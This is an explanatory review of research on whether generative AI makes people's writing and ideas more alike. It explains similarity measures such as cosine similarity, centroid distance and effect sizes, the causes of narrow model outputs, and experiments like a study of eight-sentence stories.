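# Does Using Generative AI Make People Think Alike? Separating the Effects of AI from the Effects of Writing

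## What is claimed and how similarity is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material on request. Most studies of how it affects people's work have used large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. A very large number of people now consult the same few models, and researchers in psychology and computer science have asked whether this makes people's work more alike. They use the term "homogenisation" for a fall in the differences between people's outputs, ideas or ways of thinking.

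### The claim

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani make the broadest claim in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, March 2026). They argue that LLMs narrow language, perspective and reasoning together. They say that LLMs reproduce the most common patterns in their training text, users adopt those patterns, and later models train on what those users write.

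As evidence about language, they cite Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays that an LLM has polished. Polishing makes the texts more similar in complexity and makes it harder to predict the author's politics, personality, gender or age from them. As evidence about perspective, they cite tests in which GPT-3.5 answered questionnaires on values and morality 1,000 times. Its answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures and were closest to the answers typical of rich Western democracies. They also cite an experiment in which people wrote with a model set up to favour or disfavour social media. The writers tended to adopt the model's stance, and their opinions shifted in a later survey.

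On reasoning, the same article cites experiments in which people using ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, but the ideas were more similar across participants. Sourati and his co-authors also fear that the step-by-step style of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model shows its reasoning, will displace more intuitive ways of solving problems. In one task, sorting vehicles by a rule with a few exceptions, this prompting made GPT-4o four times slower to learn the correct labels.

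Some of this evidence is about people, but the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o results are only about models. A model whose answers hardly vary could narrow its users' thinking, but only if they adopt those answers, and whether they do needs separate evidence. The claim also extends to people who never use a chatbot. Sourati told Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, that if many people around him spoke and thought in one way, he would feel pressure to do the same.

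The article, which the journal labeled "Opinion", builds its argument from other researchers' studies and reports no new experiment. The largest gap is the long-term effects of relying on LLMs, which the article lists as an unanswered question because nobody has followed the same users long enough to see whether their memory or reasoning changes.

Sourati and colleagues also grant that some standardisation is useful. Too much variety makes it harder for people to coordinate and understand each other, and a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak a nonstandard dialect. Text that no longer reveals its author's traits also protects privacy, because it is harder to use for monitoring or discrimination. But they point out that people at risk of Alzheimer's disease show early signs in their language, such as missing function words and repetition, which an LLM may remove when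 it tidies their sentences. Whether homogenisation happens and whether it does harm are therefore separate questions, and most of the experiments address the first.

### Outputs, ideas and unaided thinking

The word "homogenised" runs together three things: the finished outputs, the ideas in them, and the thinking a person does without help.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) measured similarity between finished texts. A petition website gave users in some countries an AI writing tool, and the study compared petitions from those countries with petitions from countries without it, before and after the change. The tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056, or 23% of the earlier average of 0.240. Because this measure compares whole texts, it can rise when petitions sound more alike, even if people's demands are as varied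 as before.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a 2025 reanalysis that included a task in which people invented toys. Only 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT's help were unique, in that no other idea overlapped with them in meaning, compared with all of the ideas from people working alone. Toy design was the most extreme case among the tasks in the reanalysis, so the 6% figure does not show the usual size of the effect.

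Unaided thinking is the hardest to study, because the researcher has to take the AI away and measure again. An effect that remains when people later work without AI is a carry-over. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cites work in which homogenisation persisted after the assistance ended. Only this kind of evidence supports the strong reading, that AI makes people *think* alike. The petition and toy results could arise if people accepted similar suggestions without any change in their own thinking.

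A result about outputs does not necessarily hold for ideas. Two students who each ask an LLM to polish an essay may hand in texts with the same rhythm but opposite conclusions. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) separates outputs from ideas fairly cleanly in an experiment on metaphors. The variety of the whole pool of metaphors fell when AI supplied the ideas, but not when people came up with their own ideas and AI refined them.

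### Between people and within one person

Imagine that Ann, Ben and Cara each list uses for a brick. Ann gives three uses in building, Ben three in cooking and Cara three in art, so together they have nine different ideas. Now all three ask the same chatbot for help, and each hands in the same six ideas, two from each category. Each person's list is longer and more varied than before, but the three lists are identical, and the group's total has dropped from nine ideas to six.

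Between-person diversity and within-person breadth moved in opposite directions here. Between-person diversity is how much the work of different people differs, and homogenisation is a fall in it. Within-person breadth is how wide a range of ideas one person covers in one text or conversation. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that ecologists have long needed the same distinction. They describe two forests that contain the same 50 species. Every plot in the first forest holds all 50, while each plot in the second holds a single species, which varies from plot to plot. Counting the species in each whole forest gives 50 both times and misses this difference.

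Schaeffer and his co-authors apply this to LLMs, with models in place of plots, but the arithmetic works just as well for people. Each member of a group may have a narrow or broad range of ideas, and those ranges may be similar or different across members. The remedy depends on which combination applies. Encouraging each person to range more widely does little for a group whose members already share the same broad range.

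Something like the brick example seems to happen in practice. According to Grimmett's account of the research, individuals using an LLM often produce more ideas in more detail, while groups whose members use LLMs produce fewer and less creative ideas than groups that pool their own efforts. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a related pattern, in which judges rate each person's AI-assisted work as more creative even though the works resemble one another more. Quality is a separate measure, since a story can be better without being broader. When an article reports that AI "increased creativity" or "reduced diversity", it helps to check whether the result is for individuals or groups.

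Nearly all the people in these studies typed their work and read the AI's replies on a screen. Modi Jain and Wang (2026) point out in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* that writing may itself change how people express and develop ideas, so the results may combine the effect of AI with the effect of writing.

### Turning texts into angles

To say that a group's texts have become 23% more similar, a researcher first has to turn the texts into numbers. Researchers usually do this with a separate program called an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One popular small model produces 384 numbers for any text, whether it is a sentence or a page.

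A list of 384 numbers defines an arrow in a space of 384 dimensions, just as a pair of numbers defines an arrow on a sheet of paper. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows. For embeddings *x* and *y* the formula is

cos θ = (x · y) / (|x| |y|),

where *x · y* is the sum of the products of matching entries and |x| is the length of the arrow. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Negative values, down to −1, are possible but uncommon for ordinary text.

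The standard summary for a whole group is mean pairwise similarity, which is the average cosine across all pairs of texts. Four texts give six pairs. For example, the four arrows might lie on a flat sheet, first at 0, 20, 40 and 60 degrees and then closer together at 0, 5, 10 and 15 degrees.

| Position of the four texts | Angles between the six pairs | Cosines of those angles | Mean pairwise cosine |
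|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° | 20° (three pairs), 40° (two), 60° (one) | 0.940, 0.766, 0.500 | 0.81 |
| 0°, 5°, 10°, 15° | 5° (three pairs), 10° (two), 15° (one) | 0.996, 0.985, 0.966 | 0.99 |

The spread in degrees has shrunk to a quarter of its original size, but the cosine similarity has risen by only 0.18. Cosines change slowly at small angles, so when texts are already similar, a rise of 0.01 or 0.02 may reflect a substantial narrowing of the spread.

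Similarity does not always increase when AI is involved. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), AI agents joined some online discussions. The posts that people wrote in those discussions had a mean pairwise similarity of 0.30 or 0.31, depending on the agents' style, compared with 0.40 in discussions without AI.

Another common measure is how close each text's embedding lies to the centroid, which is the average of all the embeddings in a group. The metaphor experiment compared each metaphor with the centroid of all the *other* metaphors written under the same conditions. Leaving out the text being measured matters in a small group, where each text pulls the centroid noticeably towards itself.

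Distance to the centroid and mean pairwise similarity are closely related. If every arrow has length 1, the centroid is shorter than 1 whenever the arrows point in different directions, because they partly cancel. Schaeffer and colleagues give the relation. The spread of *n* texts is

Q = 1 − |centroid|²,

and the mean pairwise cosine equals 1 − Q × n/(n − 1). For the texts at 0, 20, 40 and 60 degrees, the centroid has length 0.925, so Q is 0.144, and 1 − 0.144 × 4/3 gives 0.81 again.

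This form also splits into two parts. If each person contributes the same number of texts, the total spread equals the average spread within each person plus the spread between people's centroids. If Ann's two ideas lie at 0 and 10 degrees and Ben's at 80 and 90, the spread within each person is 0.01 and the spread between them is 0.41, for a total of 0.42. If, after both have used a chatbot, Ann's ideas lie at 0 and 60 degrees and Ben's at 10 and 70, the spread within each person rises to 0.25, the spread between them falls to 0.01, and the total falls to 0.26. A study needs several texts per person to report both parts, since with only one text from each it can only report how the texts differ from each other.

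### What a score of 0.8 means

A cosine similarity score means almost nothing on its own, because the embedding model largely determines the scale. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), pairs of comments drawn at random had an average cosine of 0.924 with one embedding model (DeBERTa), 0.520 with another (BGE) and 0.111 with a third (mpnet). Percentage changes also depend on this scale. The petition site's rise of 0.056 is 23% of its baseline of 0.240, but would be only 6% of a baseline of 0.924. Comparing raw scores or percentages between studies that used different embedding models is therefore a mistake.

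The task also affects similarity scores. In a 2025 paper on what they called the "Artificial Hivemind", Jiang and colleagues counted two LLM responses as convergent when their cosine similarity exceeded 0.8. Their baseline was responses to different prompts, which typically score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two sensible answers to the same question will beat that baseline, since they share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. They examined responses from 43 of the original models and selected pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. In one such pair, one metaphor described time as a river and the other described it as a thief. These pairs had a median cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

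Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs still passed 0.8 about two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. So the stricter comparison still shows some convergence, but much less than the contrast with 0.11 suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues had no human answers to the same prompts. They tried to collect some online but suspected that most of the submissions came from LLMs. Experiments that assign people to work with or without AI have a great advantage because the group without AI provides a human baseline, as long as its members really don't use AI.

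Mean pairwise cosine similarity also doesn't show how responses are distributed within a group. A mean near 0.8 could come from a pool in which most responses share one idea and a minority differ, or equally from a pool of mild variations on a single theme. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, collected 50 responses from each, and had an LLM (Claude Fable 5) label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses, followed by a long tail of rarer comparisons. Someone trying to restore variety would want to know about these rarer comparisons, but the mean cosine does not reveal them.

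Embedding similarity may also fail to capture whether two responses share an idea. In the 43-model data, the cosine similarity of two responses only modestly predicted whether an LLM labeller had assigned them to the same idea. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mismatch with proposals for washing clothes with less water. One proposal uses pressurised carbon dioxide and another uses water near its critical point. Experts see the same principle in both, cleaning with a pressurised fluid, but an embedding may mostly reflect the different vocabulary. The opposite error occurs when proposals share vocabulary but work differently. Two proposals may both mention microbubbles, but in one the bubbles stick to the dirt and float it away, while in the other ultrasound makes them scrub it loose.

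Yang and colleagues break each idea into its purpose, mechanism and concrete implementation, and compare the parts separately. Their scores agreed with the judgements of 12 experts 31% better than those of the best embedding method they tested. Hardly any of the homogenisation experiments used a tool like this, so their findings about "ideas" are mostly about embeddings of the texts that contain them. These embeddings can overstate similarity when an LLM puts different ideas in the same phrases, and understate it when an LLM rewords a stock idea in many ways.

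### Counting words and sizing effects

The type-token ratio is a cruder measure that doesn't require embeddings. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The dog chased the cat and the cat ran" has nine words, six of them different, for a ratio of 0.67. A high ratio means a varied vocabulary. The ratio describes a single text, so it doesn't directly measure whether two people's texts are alike, and two identical essays could both have high ratios.

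*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found no standard method for measuring variety of wording across a set of texts, and suggested reporting several scores together. One is the compression ratio, which measures how much a computer can shrink the file, since repetitive text shrinks more.

Whatever similarity measure they use, many studies report the size of a difference as a standardised effect size. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from its group's average. If texts written with AI average 0.34 on some similarity measure, texts written without it average 0.30, and the standard deviation is 0.08, then *d* is 0.5. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Hedges' *g* is *d* corrected for small samples, which otherwise slightly exaggerate the effect. With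 20 people in each group, a *d* of 0.50 becomes a *g* of 0.49.

Standardising removes the arbitrary scale of the embedding model, so reviews that combine many studies rely on *d* and *g*. But it introduces an ambiguity, because the standard deviation may describe single pairs of texts or each person's average over many pairs. Averages vary less than single pairs, so the same difference between groups yields a larger *d* when researchers compute it from averages.

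### Longer texts look more alike

Text length distorts many of these measures, most plainly the type-token ratio, which falls as longer texts reuse more words. Writing the sentence about the dog and the cat twice lowers the ratio from 0.67 to 0.33 without changing the vocabulary. *Applying Text Mining to Analyze Human Question Asking in Creativity Research* (2025) describes a corrected version of the ratio that adjusts for length. *The Evolution of Language in Social Media Comments* (2024) reports that Yule's K, an older index of how often words recur, is almost independent of length, unlike many other measures of vocabulary.

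Embeddings have a less obvious form of the same problem. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) compared the questions "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?", whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.06. Repeating each question many times raised the similarity to 0.42 without changing the meaning of either question.

Real comments behave similarly. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* cut each of 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. Although the authors and topics stayed the same, a homogeneity score that depends on the length of the average embedding vector rose with text length, from 0.452 to 0.612 with the BGE embedding model. That change is far larger than the petition site's 0.056, though the scales differ. The embeddings of longer comments lie closer to a direction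 that all the texts share, and therefore closer to each other. Subtracting the average embedding is a common fix, but it introduces its own distortion.

This matters because LLMs often change how much people write. If people using ChatGPT write more elaborate answers, as Sourati and colleagues report, comparing raw cosines will tend to show homogenisation even where none exists. Breadth scores can err in the other direction. Modi Jain and Wang's measure of the range of ideas in a conversation correlated at 0.943 with the number of words before they adjusted for it. Careful researchers compare texts of equal length, cut them to the same length, or calculate how large a difference length alone would produce.

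### A hundred people are not 4,950 observations

Among 100 people there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Each person's text appears in 99 of them, so one eccentric writer lowers 99 similarity scores. Treating the pairs as 4,950 separate pieces of evidence therefore makes almost any difference look certain. Political scientists have the same problem with pairs of countries, and *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) sets out a method that treats only pairs with no member in common as independent. A group of 100 people can form at most 50 such pairs at one time.

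Even a weak dependence between pairs makes a margin of error that ignores it much too narrow. Suppose the scores of two pairs that share a person correlate at 0.1. Each pair shares a person with 196 others, so the true variance of the group's average is 1 + 196 × 0.1 = 20.6 times what it would be if the pairs were independent. The margin of error should be about 4.5 times as wide, and the 4,950 pairs carry roughly as much information as 240 independent ones.

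A researcher can address this problem by giving each text its own term in the statistical model, averaging the comparisons for each text, or running a permutation test. This test shuffles the labels "with AI" and "without AI" among the texts many times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one.

Averaging only partly helps, because each person's average still depends on everyone else's text. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) therefore uses a jackknife, which recalculates the result with each participant left out in turn and bases the margin of error on how much the results vary. These corrections are meant to change how confident we should be that the difference between the groups is real, not the estimate of that difference.

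## Why a shared source of suggestions makes work more alike

In the brick example, the three lists became identical because the chatbot gave Ann, Ben and Cara the same six uses. Real chatbots rarely give different people exactly the same list. Their users' work should become more alike when the suggestions vary less and when people use more of them.

### How narrow the source is

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 LLMs and 102 people recruited online. In the Alternative Uses Test, test-takers list creative uses for everyday objects, which in this study were a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. In Forward Flow, they start from a word such as "candle" and give the next word that comes to mind, up to 20 times. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Models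 from one developer might resemble each other for trivial reasons, so the main statistics use seven models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B.

The researchers scored each answer's originality automatically, using embeddings. They measured variability as the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the answers of two different models or two different people.

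| Test | Originality, LLMs | Originality, people | Variability, LLMs | Variability, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Taken individually, the models' answers were slightly more original than people's on two of the three tests, and people's were more original on the third, Forward Flow. But on every test the models' answers were much more alike than people's, with standardised differences between 1.4 and 2.2. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻⁷⁰, overstate the certainty because they were calculated as if every pair were independent, and seven models make only 21 pairs per object.

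Longer answers look more alike, so Wenger and Kenett reworded the Alternative Uses prompt until the models' answers were about as short as people's. They also compared one-word uses alone, where models scored 0.708 and people scored 0.850. That gap is half the size of the original one, so format may explain some of the original gap but probably not all of it. Online participants might also have used an LLM, but answers that other researchers had collected in person, before LLMs became common, were about as varied as theirs.

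Using a different company's chatbot doesn't seem to make work much less alike. Five Llama models had an average distance of 0.441 from each other on a longer list of objects, and the unrelated models had an average distance of 0.445.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used real requests to chatbots instead of psychological tests. It took 100 open-ended requests from conversation logs and collected 50 answers to each from each of more than 70 models. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers overlapped word for word. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o (November 2024 version) both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

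The 0.8 threshold is weaker evidence than it seems, for the reasons Schaeffer and colleagues gave, and Jiang and colleagues themselves call their cross-prompt reference a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Their study has no human answers to the same requests, so it can't show that models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that "time is a river" goes back at least to Heraclitus, so a group of people might favour it too. Wenger and Kenett's data provide a human comparison for short creative tasks, but not for the advice and marketing copy in Jiang's set.

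Answers from different providers' models have not become more varied over time. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the Alternative Uses Test and Jiang's 100 requests to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared models from different providers within each of nine release periods. The average distance between models' answers on the uses test fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Both declines appeared in all 1,000 resamplings of the models. However, the study didn't control for answer length, so if newer models write longer lists of uses, some of the decline on the uses test could come from length.

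### Where the narrowness comes from

Each stage of building and running a chatbot could make its answers less varied. Pretraining on a huge collection of text produces a base model, which can continue any passage but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example answers, and preference training rewards the kinds of answer that raters prefer. When the chatbot replies, the software picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities that the model assigns.

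Wenger suspects that AI models give similar answers because they have all learned from roughly the whole internet, according to heise's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) also points to overlapping training data, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because most companies don't disclose their data.

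Better evidence comes from experiments on open models. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked base models to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and got varied answers. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, without any fine-tuning, 87% of the completions from Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river, while most completions from OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B compared it to a thief.

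The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama base model on a small set of examples that included one odd metaphor for each topic, such as time as a sandwich. The model still described time as a river, and it took five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor to change its answer. A single example of a metaphor the model already tended to use was enough to make that metaphor more frequent. Pretraining seems to establish which metaphors a model tends to use, and later training seems to make them more frequent. But the experiment covered only five metaphor topics and one fine-tuned model, and a preliminary check found that a comparison's frequency in the pretraining text did not by itself predict which one would become dominant.

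The case against preference training starts with the raters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to give the higher helpfulness score to the answer that a base model considered more probable. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and they derive what it does to a model. Among equally good answers, ideal preference training changes each probability *p* in the base model to a new one proportional to

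p^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Here α is the strength of the raters' bias and β is how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which favours answers that were already common. Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 60% of its answers, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 10%. With γ = 2, these shares become 78%, 20% and 2%.

The bias looks well supported, with α estimated at 0.57 and 0.65 using two different base models. It is less clear how much of the narrowing the bias explains, because raters may prefer one of two equally correct answers for its clarity and not only for its familiarity.

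Researchers also disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an analysis in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it, whereas Fortier and her co-authors found strong convergence before preference training began. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They measured diversity in two versions of the open model Olmo 3 after each stage, across 15 tasks. The version trained on the reasoning of only two other models lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and 4% in preference training. The version trained on a wider range of sources lost 38% and then 23%. Both kept little more than a third of the original diversity, but the split between stages differed, so the stage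 at which a model loses diversity seems to depend on the data its developers use.

Some of that loss was beneficial. On tasks with checkable answers, part of the lost variety was mistakes. In story writing, diversity fell by 63%, but an LLM judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

One possible cause of similar answers is sampling, the way the software picks each word. Users of many systems can change a setting called temperature, which controls how often the software picks less probable words. Wenger and Kenett found that a higher temperature made answers more varied but soon produced gibberish, according to Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought*. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work that found temperature was only weakly related to novelty and more strongly related to incoherence.

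Language models often repeat the same answer even when asked to choose at random. In an example from *training language models for controlled stochasticity*, Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts on which every option should be equally likely, and more than 94% of calls gave the same one. On some prompts, the favourite led by more than 14 units on a natural-logarithm scale, or odds of over a million to one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves a 14-unit lead to 7, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one. The narrowness comes mostly from the probabilities the model has learned, and changing the sampling settings can do little to reduce it.

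Models' output does not have to be this narrow. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two independent answers to a survey question match. In three of four small models, answers matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real people's answers did. After enough fine-tuning on real respondents' answers, all four models came close to the human level. On programming tasks, some of the models were more varied than people before fine-tuning. Surveys and code are very different from fiction, but the result suggests that developers could get more variety if they trained for it.

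### A model with two sources

The following model is only an illustration. Treat an idea as a position on a line, and suppose that a person's output is a blend:

output = (1 − w) × own idea + w × suggestion,

where *w* is the weight the person gives to the suggestion. The suggestion is independent of the person's own idea. Multiplying a quantity by a number multiplies its variance by the square of that number, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The variance between people is therefore

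(1 − w)² × variance of own ideas + w² × variance of suggestions.

Suppose people's own ideas have a variance of 1 and everyone weights their own ideas and the suggestions equally (*w* = 0.5). If the suggestions are as varied as people's own ideas, the variance between people is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If the suggestions have a variance of only 0.2, the variance between people falls to 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30.

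Only the fall in variance between people from 0.50 to 0.30 comes from the AI's narrowness. The fall from 1 to 0.50 would have happened with any independent source as varied as the people themselves, perhaps a human partner, because unusual ideas from the two sources tend to be diluted when people average them. A study that compared these AI users with people working alone would find the combined fall from 1 to 0.30, and might attribute all of it to the AI. At this weight, suggestions would need at least three times the variance of people's own ideas to avoid reducing the variance between people.

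The split between these two effects changes with the weight.

| Weight on the suggestion (w) | Suggestions as varied as own ideas | Narrow suggestions (variance 0.2) | Part due to narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The AI's narrow range of suggestions has little effect on how similar people's work is when they use only a little of what it gives them, but when they hand in its output as their own work, the similarity depends entirely on how narrow that range is.

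The figure of 0.2 is invented. For a rough check, it can be replaced with 0.62, because the models' variability on the Alternative Uses Test was 62% of people's. With equal weights, the variance is then 0.41, so the AI's narrowness would account for 0.09 of the fall. But the 62% figure comes from models made by different companies, and a group whose members all use the same chatbot may draw on a narrower source.

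### Rejecting, resisting and steering

The model's most fragile assumption is that people blend suggestions with their own ideas. People often accept a suggestion whole or reject it whole. If half of them submit the suggestion and the other half submit their own idea, and both sources centre on the same point, the variance is the average of the two sources' variances. It stays at 1.00 if the suggestions are as varied as people's own ideas, and falls to 0.60 if they are narrow. The whole fall in this version comes from the narrowness of the suggestions, not from adding a second source. How much of the homogenisation is due to AI therefore depends on whether people blend suggestions with their own ideas or choose between them, which few measures of finished text can detect.

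How much weight people give the AI's suggestions also varies with the person and the task. In *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, Ghafouri (2025) proposes that people defer to the AI when the effort they save outweighs any expected loss in quality. He predicts that they will defer more on harder tasks, and that people who question and recombine what the AI gives them can end up with more variety across fields, even if each field becomes more uniform. These predictions are testable, but the article doesn't test them.

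Some people may deliberately avoid a suggestion. In the formula, the suggestion then has a negative weight and people's own ideas have a weight above 1, so the variance between people rises. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) presents a tool for avoiding common suggestions. It asks a small Qwen2.5 model the same question 12 times, marks the common answers on a map, and generates text further from them as the user moves a slider. The tool's text was 85% to 167% more diverse than ordinary output, though people's finished work might differ less. In a study with 16 regular AI users, 69% said they would use the strong setting for several tasks, compared with 19% for the ordinary versions.

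When people steer the chatbot, its suggestions are no longer independent of their own ideas. A person who tells it about her grandmother's kitchen will get suggestions about that kitchen, which resemble her own ideas more than they resemble a stranger's. The formula then gains a third term, 2w(1 − w) times the covariance between own ideas and suggestions. With equal weights, narrow suggestions and a correlation of 0.5, the variance rises from 0.30 to 0.41. If steering also makes the suggestions as varied as people's own ideas, the variance rises to 0.75.

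It is uncertain how much ordinary prompting can vary a model's answers. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be bold and promised them $200 for the best score, variability on the uses test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human 0.738. Even telling them to be bland and unoriginal raised it, to 0.492. Schaeffer and his co-authors tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt. The most effective ones reduced the most common idea's share of the answers that a labeller could classify from 48% to about 35%, but did not reliably increase the number of different ideas. Zhang's team had more success in creative writing. They asked for several answers with a probability for each, which made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. This gives users more options, but their work will still become more alike if they all pick the most obvious one.

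These tests changed everyone's prompt in the same way, whereas real users each write their own. Small differences in wording may not make the answers differ much, since Jiang and colleagues found word-for-word overlaps even between answers to paraphrases of the same request. More specific instructions make individual ideas more novel, but in *IDEAFix* (2026) the models' ideas still leaned heavily towards digital technology. A designer could instead give each user an AI with a different persona, as some of the experiments on ideas have done.

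## Experiments on ideas: AI suggestions compared with no help

Researchers can test whether AI suggestions make people's work more alike by offering suggestions to some people but not others and comparing the results. The best-known experiment of this kind used very short stories.

### Eight-sentence stories

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for readers aged about 15 to 24. They randomly assigned each writer a setting (the open seas, the jungle or another planet) and a level of access to AI. Of the 293 writers in the analysis, 95 worked without AI, 100 could request one story idea from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and 98 could request up to five. Each idea was three sentences long.

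The button sent GPT-4 the same one-line request each time, changing only the story's setting, and writers could not reply to the model or copy its text. Of the writers who had the button, 88% asked for at least one idea, and those who could request up to five took 2.55 on average. Doshi and Hauser kept people who never clicked in their assigned groups, so the results measure the effect of having access to AI ideas. The effect of reading one may be somewhat larger.

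Another 600 people then rated about six stories each on nine-point scales, before they learned that some writers had used AI. The novelty score averages ratings of how novel, original and rare the story seemed. The usefulness score averages ratings of how well the story suited its audience, how feasible it would be to develop into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to take it on.

| Outcome | Access to one idea | Access to five ideas | What the percentage is a share of |
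|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.207 (5.4%) | +0.311 (8.1%) | Average rating without AI |
| Usefulness | +0.185 (3.7%) | +0.453 (9.0%) | Average rating without AI |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.871 (10.7%) | +0.718 (8.9%) | Range of scores without AI |
| Similarity to an AI idea | +4.29 (5.2%) | +4.11 (5.0%) | Average score without AI |

The gains in novelty and usefulness were modest, at less than half a point on a nine-point scale. They were mostly among writers who had scored low on the Divergent Association Task, the test of listing unrelated words that everyone took beforehand. When these writers had access to five ideas, their stories were rated 10.7% higher for novelty and 11.5% higher for usefulness, which brought them level with the stories of high scorers. High scorers gained almost nothing. When writers rated their own stories, the groups did not differ.

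The stories by writers with access to AI were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma in which each writer does better by using the AI, but readers get a narrower range of stories if everyone uses it.

### A rise of 10.7%, or of 1%

Doshi and Hauser scored each story by its cosine similarity to the centroid of the other stories in its group, multiplied by 100. Access to one AI idea raised this score by 0.871 points, which is 10.7% of the 8.10-point gap between the highest and lowest scores in the unaided group.

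Similarity itself rose by about 1% with one idea and 0.8% with five, from an average score of 89.96 for unaided stories. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025), which later adapted the experiment, reprints the original study's regression results, which include this average. The paper describes the similarity scores as rising by 10.7% and 8.9%, but those percentages don't measure growth in similarity itself.

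The standard deviation is a more stable measure of the size of the effect than the range or a percentage of the average. The range depends on the two most extreme stories and tends to grow as more people take part. A percentage of the average makes the effect look tiny because all the scores are near the top of the scale. The reprinted standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 1.6 points among unaided stories, so access to one idea raised similarity by a little over half a standard deviation, and access to five by a little under half. By the usual convention, that is a medium effect.

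The last row of the table gives evidence about why stories written with AI were more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the first AI idea its writer had seen or, if the writer had seen none, with a random AI idea for the same setting. Unaided stories had an average similarity score of 82.85, and access to AI raised the score by more than four points, so the writers had evidently taken something from the particular ideas they read. Having more ideas to choose from did not clearly reduce similarity, since the small difference between the one-idea and five-idea groups is well within the margin of error.

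Length could also have contributed, because the eight-sentence rule did not fix the number of words. When Wan and Kalman used the same task, stories averaged 159 words for writers with access to AI and 145 for unaided writers, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in their small sample.

### Two estimates of the average effect

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate studies into an average, have examined the diversity of AI-assisted work. One average is about two and a half times the other.

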